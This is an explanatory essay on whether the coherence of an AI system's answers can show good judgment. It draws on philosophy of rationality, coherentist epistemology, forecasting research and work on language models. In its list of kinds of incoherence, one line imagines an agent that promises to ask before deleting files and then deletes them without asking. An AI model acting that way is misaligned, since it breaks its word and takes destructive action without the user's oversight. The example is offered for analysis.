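# Can coherence show that an AI system has good judgment?

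## What does it mean to assess judgment by its coherence?

Judgment is the ability to reach sound conclusions when the available facts do not settle the question. The obvious way to assess it is to compare a person's conclusions with what turned out to be true, as we do with weather forecasts. Researchers call this agreement with the facts correspondence. They also assess coherence, which is how well a person's beliefs, choices, values and reasons fit together across different questions. Coherence can be assessed without knowing the outcomes. For example, if someone gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain, we already know that at least one of the numbers is wrong, because they add up to more than 100%.

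People who study AI are interested in coherence because many of the questions AI systems now receive have no ground truth, meaning no known correct answer to score a reply against. A forecast for 2050 can't be checked until then, which is too late for anyone deciding today. Whether a city should accept higher rents in exchange for more parkland is partly a question of values. A person who asks a chatbot whether to move an ageing parent into care may never find out if the advice was good.

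Developers have also started to leave more to the judgment of their models. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document describing the character it wants those models to have. *Claude's Constitution* weighs two ways of guiding a model's behaviour. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, but they fail in situations their writers never imagined. Judgment can adapt to those situations, though "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". The document mostly favours judgment and keeps firm rules for a few cases where an error would be very serious. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. When it announced the new one, the company said that models need to understand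 why it wants certain behaviour in order to cope with new situations.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, makes a similar argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software on a user's behalf. Agents may face too many situations for anyone to write a rule for each, and having a human review every decision would remove most of their usefulness. Relying on their judgment instead makes them harder to evaluate. An assessor can check whether a model broke a rule, but needs some other standard to check whether it judged well when nobody has the answer.

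### How a language model produces an answer

The systems in question are language models, programs that take a stretch of text and compute how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever kind of text it is given, whether a sermon or a forum argument. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good replies and reinforce the replies that human raters or other models rank highly. At Anthropic, Claude models use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank candidate replies, which the company can then use to train later models.

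A language model writes its reply to a prompt by sampling. It computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Many recent models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Because the draw is usually partly random, the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. The probabilities also depend on the whole prompt, so the answer sometimes changes when the prompt is reworded in a way that shouldn't matter.

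Anyone who tests a model's judgment has to decide what counts as its answer. In other ways, models are convenient to test. A person may remember an earlier answer and repeat it to appear consistent, whereas a model asked the same question in a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier reply. Researchers who speak of a model's beliefs or preferences have measured a pattern in such replies.

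### Gold and silver standards

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond argued that much of the disagreement about how well people reason comes from researchers using different standards. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, traces those standards to philosophy. According to the correspondence theory of truth, a belief is true if it matches the facts. Nineteenth-century idealist philosophers objected that people reach facts only through perception and judgment, so checking a belief against the facts amounts to checking it against more beliefs. This led them to a coherence theory, in which truth is consistency among beliefs.

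Psychologists took the terms "correspondence" and "coherence" from philosophy but dropped most of the metaphysics. A correspondence test compares a person's answers with events, and a coherence test compares them with logic, the laws of probability or the person's other answers. Hammond observed that people tend to look competent on correspondence tests and foolish on coherence tests. Dunwoody thinks this is broadly right, but points out that researchers on both sides have used both kinds of test. He also adds a criterion that Hammond left out, whether a belief helps its holder reach a goal. A false belief can meet this criterion, since someone who overrates his chances may try more often and so succeed more often.

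Judgments can be coherent without corresponding to the facts. Dunwoody quotes an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which a person puts the probability of heads at 90% and of tails at 10%. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%, but the person is wrong about the coin. Beliefs that matched the facts in every respect would have to be coherent, because the facts are consistent with one another. Coherence is therefore necessary for getting everything right, but far from sufficient. All judges are only partly right, and how closely coherence is related to accuracy among them is an empirical question.

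Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call coherence and correspondence the two "gold standards" of judgment. They found that people with outstanding forecasting records matched or beat other groups on tests of coherence. Often neither standard is available, as when someone evaluates a physician's diagnosis, an instructor's grade or a judge's sentence. For such cases they describe two "silver standards", consistency (giving similar judgments to similar cases) and discrimination (giving different judgments to different cases). A good judge needs both, since an examiner who gives every essay a B is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish good essays from bad ones. In work on language models, consistency usually has a narrower meaning, which is giving the same answer when a question is repeated.

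An experiment by Skånér, Strender and Bring (1998), described by Mellers and colleagues, shows how inconsistency can reveal error without ground truth. Twenty-seven general practitioners read 45 descriptions based on real patients and estimated the probability that each had heart failure. Five of the descriptions appeared twice. The experimenters could not find out what had become of the patients, so they could not check the estimates against outcomes. In 13% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, so at least one of them must have been more than 10 points from the correct figure, whatever that was. In 62% of the repeated cases, the gap was 10 points or less. We can conclude much less from these cases, because two estimates can agree closely and both be badly wrong.

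### What has to fit with what

Kiesewetter and Worsnip collect many forms of incoherence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), and people who test language models have added a few that suit their subject. The main ones differ in what the tester compares:

- Among beliefs: a man believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs.
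- Among probabilities: a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a drought next year and a 60% chance to a drought or a flood.
- Among preferences: a shopper prefers strawberries to apples, apples to cherries, and cherries to strawberries.
- Across similar cases: an adviser condemns a lie that costs a friend £100, excuses one that costs her £1,000, and can name no other difference between them.
- Between reasons and verdicts: a model writes that a treatment's risks outweigh its benefits and then recommends the treatment.
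- Between words and deeds: an agent states that it will ask before deleting files and then deletes them without asking.

Some kinds of coherence are easier to mark than others. The philosopher Alex Worsnip, in *Coherence*, separates formal clashes from a looser kind of misfit. Contradictory beliefs clash whatever they are about, and their form is enough to show it. The belief that the cat has muddy paws also fits poorly with the belief that the cat has not been outside, but seeing this requires some knowledge of cats and mud, and the misfit disappears if the cat has been playing in a tub of mud indoors. A computer can mark a test of formal coherence, but a test of the looser kind needs a marker who knows what is evidence for what, which reintroduces some outside knowledge.

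*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (Fullhart and Martinez 2023) gives a general account of when attitudes clash. Roughly, a person's attitudes cohere if there is a logically possible world in which she has those attitudes and all of them are satisfied at once. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention when the person carries it out. The cook's three beliefs clash because there is no possible world in which all of them are true. The account has more trouble explaining why a woman is incoherent if she believes she ought to stop smoking but doesn't intend to, because her belief can be true while she keeps smoking. Kiesewetter and Worsnip raise this difficulty for accounts of this general type in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It matters for assessing agents whose actions don't match their words, because that mismatch is seldom a logical inconsistency.

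Coherence may also require more than avoiding conflict. Beliefs about the price of copper and the date of Easter do not conflict, but they hardly support one another either. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue on these grounds that philosophers have been wrong to treat coherence as the mere absence of incoherence. They define it instead by the support that attitudes give one another. An AI system may therefore give few contradictory answers on a test only because the questions had little to do with one another.

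Coherence also differs from two simpler properties, consistency and robustness. Lazar distinguishes the three by what changes between one question and the next. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer when nothing changes. It is robust if it gives the same answer when only something irrelevant changes, such as the name of a person in a moral dilemma. Coherence applies when something relevant changes. The answers should then differ, but they have to make sense together.

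Even consistency is hard to judge in a system that samples its replies, because single replies can vary while the majority answer over many runs is stable. Lazar asks whether this variation makes the model incompetent or whether the majority answer is its real one, but he doesn't settle the question. He expects that repeated sampling will soon produce a fairly coherent moral agent, even while single replies still vary quite a lot.

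Lazar borrows the idea of reflective equilibrium from the political philosopher John Rawls. It is a state one reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they support each other. For Lazar, then, coherence does not require rigid loyalty to past verdicts. An agent can revise its commitments, which are the beliefs, values and principles that it has taken on and that others can hold it to in later cases. If it notices a conflict between a commitment and a new verdict, it has grounds to resolve the conflict and may revise either one. A tester who only counts departures from earlier answers will mark down an agent that has changed its mind for a good reason.

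Coherence is one part of what Lazar calls normative competence, the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, which are considerations that count for or against doing or believing something. He divides this ability into analytical competence, which is knowing which actions the reasons support, and practical competence, which is being disposed to take those actions. People can have either without the other. Someone may know what she should do and not do it, or may behave decently all her life without being able to explain why.

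Lazar asks whether a model's answers to moral dilemmas are reasonable, meaning well argued and within the range that a society can accept. He does not assume that each dilemma has a single right answer. An assessor can judge whether one answer is reasonable by reading its argument, but can assess coherence only across many cases. Lazar thinks that trust in a model outside familiar situations depends on its coherence.

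### Fitting together and answering to reasons

Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit one another, whatever their content, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons and evidence one has. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary brothers. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but after several failed attempts to fly, he also believes that he cannot. His brother Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly too. Only Tim's beliefs fit together, so a test of coherence would rank him higher. Yet he holds two beliefs that go against all his evidence, while Tom holds only one, and Tim's belief that he can fly makes him more likely to jump from a high window.

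People can respond only to reasons they are in a position to know. Fogal and Worsnip adapt a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone mistakes a glass of petrol for a gin and tonic. In one version, a barman has served it in answer to an order, and it looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other, it stands in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol. The drinker's belief is false in both versions, so it fails the test of correspondence in both. It can also fit with everything else the drinker thinks, so it may pass a test of coherence in both. To tell that the drinker in the bar is unlucky and the one in the garage is foolish, we have to ask whether the drinker's evidence supports the belief. Believing what the evidence supports is probably the closest to what people mean by good judgment, and neither gold standard tests for it directly.

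Philosophers disagree about how structural and substantive rationality relate. John Broome holds that rationality consists only of coherence. A woman who eats fish without knowing that it contains salmonella has a strong reason not to eat it, but nobody would call her irrational. Niko Kolodny doubts that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. On his view, people form beliefs because the evidence supports them, and someone whose attitudes were each supported by reasons would generally be coherent anyway. Worsnip holds that both kinds of rationality are genuine and that neither reduces to the other. Kolodny's view is the most useful for an assessor because it implies that when attitudes clash, at least one of them probably lacks the support of reasons. None of the three thinks that coherence guarantees that support.

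Judgments can be incoherent together even when none of them is unreasonable by itself. The evidence may permit a probability of either 60% or 61% that an event will happen, and so either 40% or 39% that it won't. A forecaster who picks 61% and 40% is incoherent, although each figure is acceptable by itself, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It seems sensible for a test to ignore a mismatch of one percentage point and take a mismatch of thirty seriously.

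Even when attitudes really do clash, a coherence test does not show which of them is wrong. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life but does not intend to. Philosophers disagree about what coherence requires of her. On the "narrow-scope" reading, rationality requires her to intend whatever she believes she ought to do, which has the alarming result that she is required to intend mass murder. On the "wide-scope" reading, rationality forbids only having the belief without the intention, so she can comply equally well by dropping the belief. The wide-scope reading looks more useful for assessment because it separates finding that something is wrong from choosing what to change. That choice matters because an agent can become coherent by giving up the attitude that was correct.

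### How much a passed test is worth

Coherence can be evidence of good judgment without guaranteeing it. A standard measure of the strength of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a test result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds held before the test by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose that 80% of good judges and 40% of bad judges pass some test of coherence. If a system was equally likely to be a good or a bad judge before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is a good one from 50% to 67%. A fail lowers that probability to 25%, because only 20% of good judges fail, compared with 60% of bad ones. If only one system in ten judges well, a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 18%, so a system that passes is still more likely to be a bad judge than a good one.

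Now suppose that 99% of good judges pass and so do 95% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 1.04, so a pass raises a 50% chance that a judge is good to only 51%, which makes it very weak evidence of good judgment. A fail would be more informative, lowering that 50% chance to 17%, but if half the judges are good and half are bad, only 3% of them fail.

In one problem that Mellers and colleagues gave their subjects, a patient has one of two made-up diseases, with an 80% probability of the first. One test comes out positive in 90% of patients with the first disease and 20% of patients with the second, a ratio of 4.5. Another comes out positive in 90% of patients with the second disease and 10% of patients with the first, a ratio of 9. The test for the second disease is more informative, but people tend to prefer the one that is likely to come out positive for the disease they already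 suspect. Psychologists call this the congruence bias. Someone who hopes that a model has good judgment makes the same mistake by choosing a test that a good model would surely pass, unless a bad model would often fail it.

The pass rate among bad judges is also harder to measure, because someone must first identify the bad judges using questions with known answers. Using coherence to assess judgment on questions without ground truth therefore relies on evidence from questions that have it, and on the assumption that the pass rates carry over to those that don't.

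## Why would beliefs that fit together be more likely to be true?

There is some logical reason to expect people who are wrong to fail a test of coherence, since contradictory answers cannot all be right. But they can still pass if their wrong answers are consistent with each other.

Suppose we ask someone to compare three cities, two at a time, and say which is larger. There are three pairs, so eight sets of answers are possible. Six of these put the cities in order of size. The other two go in a circle, such as Leeds larger than Bristol, Bristol larger than Cardiff, and Cardiff larger than Leeds. Someone who guesses every answer at random therefore has a 75% chance of being coherent. With five cities there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of answers. Only 120 of these put the cities in order, so the chance drops to 12%.

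Coherence tests tend to catch scattered errors and miss systematic ones. The longer test is good at catching people who guess, but it would never catch someone who thinks that cities get smaller as you go through the alphabet, because that ranking is perfectly coherent. A geographer who knows the sizes of all five cities might still fail by misreading one question.

### What incoherence costs a forecaster

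When the answers are probabilities, incoherence measurably reduces accuracy. Forecasters are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.6 that it won't. If the bill passes, her penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52. If it fails, the penalties swap and the total is still 0.52. A rival who says 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25 twice, a total of 0.50 either way, so we know before the vote that the rival will do better.

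The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that, when the penalty is squared error, for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that gets a lower penalty however events turn out. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) extended his result to a broad class of other penalties. No other set of forecasts is guaranteed a lower penalty than a coherent set.

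The proof is geometric. Each pair of forecasts is a point on a graph, with the forecast that the bill passes on one axis and the forecast that it fails on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them, where the two numbers add up to 1. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both outcomes. Squared error is squared distance, so by Pythagoras' theorem the error falls by the squared distance from the forecast to the line, which is 0.02. It drops from 0.52 to 0.50 whether the bill passes or fails. With more events, the line becomes a solid with a possible outcome at each corner, and moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the solid still brings it closer to every outcome.

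The result depends on the scoring rule. Predd and colleagues require a "proper" rule, under which forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they announce the probabilities they really hold. Squared error is proper. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says so and 0.2425 if she exaggerates to 65%. The unsquared gap between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same exaggeration lowers her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. If we score by the unsquared gap, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite have a total penalty of 1, and so do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5, so the incoherent forecaster does no worse.

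Researchers who pool many people's forecasts use the theorem. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) moved each person's probabilities to the nearest coherent set before averaging them. This didn't require knowing any outcomes.

Incoherence can be responsible for a very small part of a forecaster's penalty. In the example, it accounts for only 0.02. The theorem also shows only that some coherent forecast does better than an incoherent one, and most coherent forecasts may not. A forecaster who gives the bill a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing is coherent, but if the bill fails, her penalty is 1.62, about three times that of the forecaster who gave each outcome 60%.

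*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, gives a more serious example. One person puts a 99% probability on HIV not causing AIDS and 1% on it causing AIDS, which is coherent. Another puts 99.9% on HIV causing AIDS and 1% on it not causing AIDS, which is incoherent because the figures add up to 100.9%. HIV does cause AIDS, so the coherent person's penalty is 1.96 out of a possible 2, and the incoherent person's is about 0.0001. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast, 99.45% and 0.55%, would reduce the second person's penalty slightly, but the first person has no incoherence to correct. Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa held a view like the first person's and failed to provide timely treatment, which led to some 330,000 deaths, according to an estimate that Arkes and colleagues cite.

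### When agreement is evidence

The theorem gives forecasters a reason to make their own probabilities coherent. But an assessor is usually looking at beliefs that already fit together, and wants to know whether the fit is a sign that they are true.

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its fit with the believer's other beliefs. Most modern coherentists think coherence is a guide to which beliefs match the facts. They do not defend the coherence theory of truth, and they accept that a justified belief can fail to match the facts.

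An obvious objection is that fiction can be coherent. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-made novel may be more coherent than reality. Two equally coherent novels can also contradict each other, so coherence isn't enough to decide which to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* adds a more general worry, the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is hard to see how we could learn anything about the world outside them from coherence alone. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that come fairly directly from experience.

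In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained how coherence could be evidence of truth. Imagine that several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. If they were all saying something false, they would be very unlikely to pick the same story, because there are an enormous number of false stories they could tell. Lewis compared this to drawing repeatedly from a huge lot of marbles and getting the only white one each time. It is more likely that the witnesses are telling the truth.

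In a simple example, a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and two witnesses are each 70% reliable, meaning that each affirms the claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. If one witness affirms the claim, its probability rises to 70%. Both will affirm it 49% of the time if it is true (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% of the time if it is false (0.3 × 0.3), so if both do, the probability rises to 49/58, or about 84%. If a third such witness agrees, it rises to about 93%.

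Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit only 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Each witness is usually wrong, but if one names John, the probability that he did it rises from 10% to 30%. If two name him independently, it rises to 62%, and if three do, to 86%.

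This works only if the witnesses are independent. If the second of the two 70% reliable witnesses copies the first, his agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 70%. If he copies half the time and otherwise reports what he saw himself, his agreement raises it to about 75%. Lewis wrote that if any agreement counted as evidence, unreliable reporters would serve the truth when they had "fudged their stories into agreement".

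The witnesses must also each have some credibility of their own. If each is no better than a coin toss, their agreement leaves the probability that they are right at 50%. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, denied this in 1985, arguing that if enough independent witnesses agreed, truth-telling would eventually be the only available explanation, even if none had any credibility alone.

Olsson extended an argument of Michael Huemer's to prove that BonJour was wrong, given the usual definition of independence. A worthless report is as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports are multiplied together, so the combined ratio is still 1 however many worthless reports agree. Huemer later decided that he had defined independence and worthlessness wrongly, and he found other definitions that leave room for BonJour's view.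 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is sceptical of this response because the usual definition of independence has been so fruitful elsewhere. BonJour himself gradually moved away from coherentism.

BonJour's view probably appeals to people because they seldom know that a witness is worthless. More often they are unsure, and agreement makes them trust both the witnesses and the story more. But a witness who might be reliable already has some credibility, so agreement here does not create evidence from nothing.

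Witnesses can also be worse than chance. On a yes-or-no question, two independent witnesses who are each right only 30% of the time agree 58% of the time, as often as two who are each right 70% of the time. But if both witnesses in the less accurate pair affirm a claim, its probability falls from 50% to 16%. An assessor who knows only how often the witnesses agree can't tell the two pairs apart.

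### Why a more coherent story can be less probable

In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a more coherent story isn't necessarily more likely to be true, which seems to count against treating coherence as evidence of truth. They used a detective story, which Olsson retells. A detective believes that a Mr Dunnit had a motive for murder, that several credible witnesses claim to have seen him do it, and that another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. She then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together better, but they are less likely to all be true than her original beliefs were, because she has kept those and added another that could be false.

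Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence for the added belief. In the encyclopedia's example of the dispute, Jane says that an animal called Tweety is a bird, Carl says it cannot fly, and Rick says it is a penguin. Rick's report makes the other two fit together.

Suppose that Tweety is equally likely to be any of 100 animals in a zoo: 45 birds that fly, 45 land mammals, 5 bats, 4 penguins and an ostrich. Suppose also that Jane, Carl and Rick are independent, and that each is ten times as likely to make their claim if it is true as if it is false. The probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 5% before anyone speaks and 36% after Jane and Carl have spoken. After Rick has spoken too, the probability that all three are right is 80%, even though their combined story is more specific and started at only 4%.

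Now suppose that Rick never speaks, and we add the penguin ourselves because it would explain how a bird could be unable to fly. The full story then has a probability of 28%, lower than the 36% for the story without the penguin. So Klein and Warfield's point holds for details added only to make a story fit, but not necessarily for details that have their own evidence.

### The impossibility theorems

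The reply to Klein and Warfield left open whether greater coherence always makes a story more probable under the right conditions. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in 2003, and Olsson, in 2005, each published a proof that it does not, even when the witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and the witnesses to one story are as reliable as those to the other. The proofs apply to any measure of coherence that depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and in combination. Such a measure leaves out how reliable the witnesses are, because coherence is supposed to be a feature of what they say.

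Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, considers two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each is either completely reliable or a randomiser, who tells a given story with a probability equal to the story's prior probability, whether or not it is true. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects. In one case both witnesses say that John did it, and in another both say that the culprit is one of the same 30 people. Their agreement on John is much more striking, because two randomisers would hardly ever both name him. But John's guilt is also much less probable to start with than the guilt of someone among the 30.

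Which of these effects is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, the story about John has a probability of 99% and the story about the 30 suspects has a probability of 89%. If each has only a 2% chance, the probabilities are 9% and 33%. So whichever story a measure ranks as more coherent, that story is less probable at some level of reliability. Olsson proved that any measure that ever gives different scores to two such cases of perfect agreement has this problem.

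Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. It gives the agreement on John a score of 100 and the agreement on the 30 suspects a score of 3.3, so it ranks them in the wrong order when the witnesses are probably randomisers. Another measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives both agreements a score of 1, which avoids the mistake but doesn't help us decide which story to believe.

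Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, set out a different proof. They also require the two stories to have the same prior probability as a whole, so nobody can object that one had a head start. Their reliability score runs from 0, for a worthless source, to 1, for a source that never reports a falsehood. At 0.9 a source is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and at 0.5 it is twice as likely. They compare two stories, each made up of three claims from three sources:

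| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three claims are true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one is false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two are false | 10% | 70% |
| All three are false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability of the story after the reports, reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| Probability of the story after the reports, reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

When the sources are very reliable, two of them are unlikely to be wrong at once, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false. That was more probable for story A, so story B is more likely to be true. With less reliable sources, we also have to consider that two claims might be false. Because that was far more probable for story B, story A is now more likely to be true. A measure that ignores reliability can't rank the stories correctly in both cases. Bovens and Hartmann found that this problem doesn't arise for stories with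 only two claims, as long as the whole stories have equal prior probabilities.

### How coherentists reply

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that these proofs refute a stronger claim than a coherentist needs to make. She can say that two stories are equally coherent whenever which one is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Her claim that the more coherent story is more probable would then not apply to them. Bovens and Hartmann prefer to say that some stories cannot be compared for coherence. Either way, an assessor could not rank those stories by coherence.

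Meijs and Douven also question what the comparison should hold fixed. They describe two sets of claims that have the same prior probability as wholes. Three unrelated claims (this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, today is Thursday) can still end up more probable than three claims that support one another (this bird is black, it is a crow, it has a lifelong mate). Meijs and Douven suggest holding fixed the probability of each single claim instead, so that a set becomes more coherent as its claims become more likely to be true together. They knew of no counterexample to the coherentist's claim under this condition, but had no general proof of it. According to the encyclopedia, adding more and more conditions risks linking coherence to truth merely by definition.

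Other philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker connection. The encyclopedia describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent of two sets was usually the more probable, for almost all the established measures of coherence. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that they found better than its rivals at picking out true information. They argue that coherence is probably the best guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing. If three separate studies find that glaciers are melting, sea levels are rising and the sea surface is getting warmer, the findings seem more credible together than they would if the second study had found that sea levels were falling.

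The weaker connection is probably enough for assessing judgment, since the theorems rule out only a connection that holds without exception. But Hartmann and Trpin assume that the information comes from independent sources that are each somewhat reliable, which is much harder to defend when all the information comes from one mind or one machine.

### Is one model many witnesses?

Bovens and Hartmann note that sources acting in unison are no better than a single source. But one person's beliefs can be partly independent of each other. Someone who sees a friend across the street and then hears her voice has two pieces of evidence, because bad light would not also distort the sound. BonJour had in mind beliefs like these, which people form without inferring them from anything else. Olsson agrees that such beliefs are normally independent but notes that they could have a common cause.

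A language model's answers have a common cause, since they all come from the same weights. Asking the same question many times in separate conversations does not change this. Each answer is a separate random sample, but if the model learned something false in training, it will tend to repeat it.

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a model's usual answer is right three quarters of the time, and that it gives its usual answer in 90% of its replies to each question. A single reply is then right 70% of the time, like each of the witnesses above. If two replies agree, the probability that they are right is 74%, compared with 84% for two independent witnesses. If ten agree, it is 75%, compared with more than 99.9% for ten independent witnesses. We can learn the model's usual answer by sampling repeatedly, but once we know it, more samples give no further evidence about whether it is right. The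 true proportions will differ between models.

Answers to different questions may be closer to independent testimony. A model could have learned a town's population from a census and the number of its schools from a council report. If the number of schools is plausible for a town of that size, that is some evidence for both figures. But the model could also have taken both figures from the same mistaken article, or guessed the number of schools from the population. The answers would fit together just as well, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell how the model got them.

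If the questions come in the same conversation, the model can make its later answers fit its earlier ones, like a witness who has heard the others testify. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents this, but the answers still come from the same training. Asking several different models may help more, though probably less than it seems, because developers train them on much of the same text.

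## Are more coherent people better judges?

One person's beliefs can fit together because they are true or because they all rest on the same mistake. We can't determine from theory alone which is more common, so psychologists have tested people. Some found that more coherent people are more accurate, and others found no connection. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted as coherence and whom they tested.

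### Coherence among the best forecasters

Mellers and colleagues began with people who had already proved accurate. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people gave probabilities for world events, such as the UN General Assembly recognising a Palestinian state by a certain date. Each year the top 2% became "superforecasters".

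The researchers compared superforecasters with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. They ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186.

Most of the coherence problems called for Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In one, 1% of 40-year-old women have breast cancer, and a mammogram comes out positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't. The question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the other 990. The answer is therefore 8 out of 103, or just under 8%. These are some of the results:

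| Share who answered correctly | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Similar problem about cracked engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Similar problem about an HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a medical test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |

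Superforecasters did best on all of these, although their lead over regular forecasters on the last one could be due to chance. Superforecasters who got a Bayes problem wrong were usually about as far off as others who did. Those who got the breast cancer problem wrong missed by 44 percentage points on average.

Mellers and colleagues tested consistency and discrimination by asking people what number they would assign to phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in an imaginary intelligence report. Superforecasters tended to give a narrower range of plausible numbers for each phrase, and their numbers for "almost impossible" and "almost certain" were further apart. They were no better than the others at giving a phrase the same number when it described different events.

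Across the whole sample, the three skills were only loosely related. The correlations between them ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single score combining all the tests correlated more strongly with superforecaster status, at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second.

The groups differed in more than accuracy, though. Superforecasters worked in teams, while the regular forecasters in the study worked alone and had no training in probability. Intelligence may also explain part of the link between coherence and accuracy. In other studies that the paper cites, it correlated at about 0.2 with forecasting accuracy and 0.2 to 0.35 with performance on coherence tasks. These other explanations may not matter to an assessor, since a coherence test can be a useful sign of accuracy even if coherence isn't what makes people accurate.

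Superforecasters solved the engine problem 2.4 times as often as regular forecasters. If 2% of a tournament's participants are superforecasters and the rest do as well as the regular forecasters in the survey, a correct answer raises the chance that someone is a superforecaster only from 2% to about 5%. The engine problem tests whether people can apply the laws of probability to figures an experimenter gives them, and someone could do this well and still hold political beliefs that don't fit together.

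### Giving coherent people more weight

Collins and colleagues reanalysed six experiments in which people gave their own probabilities, to see whether a group's average answer improves when its more coherent members are given more weight.

Two of the experiments tested general knowledge. Fifty-eight psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the statements about the first man on the moon were that he was Neil Armstrong, that he was not Neil Armstrong, that he was Buzz Aldrin, and that he was either Armstrong or Aldrin. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability for "either Armstrong or Aldrin".

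Suppose a student gives 70% for Armstrong, 40% for Aldrin and 80% for one or the other. The nearest coherent answers are 60%, 30% and 90%. The researchers measured incoherence as the straight-line distance between the two sets of answers, which here is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1², or about 0.17. They then turned this distance into a weight. Under one of the formulas they tried, at a medium setting, this student's answers would count about 18% as much as a perfectly coherent student's.

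Moving answers to the nearest coherent set improves their accuracy by itself, as the previous section explained. To exclude this effect, the researchers moved everyone's answers before comparing weighted with unweighted averages. In the best case, weighting reduced the error by 21.4%.

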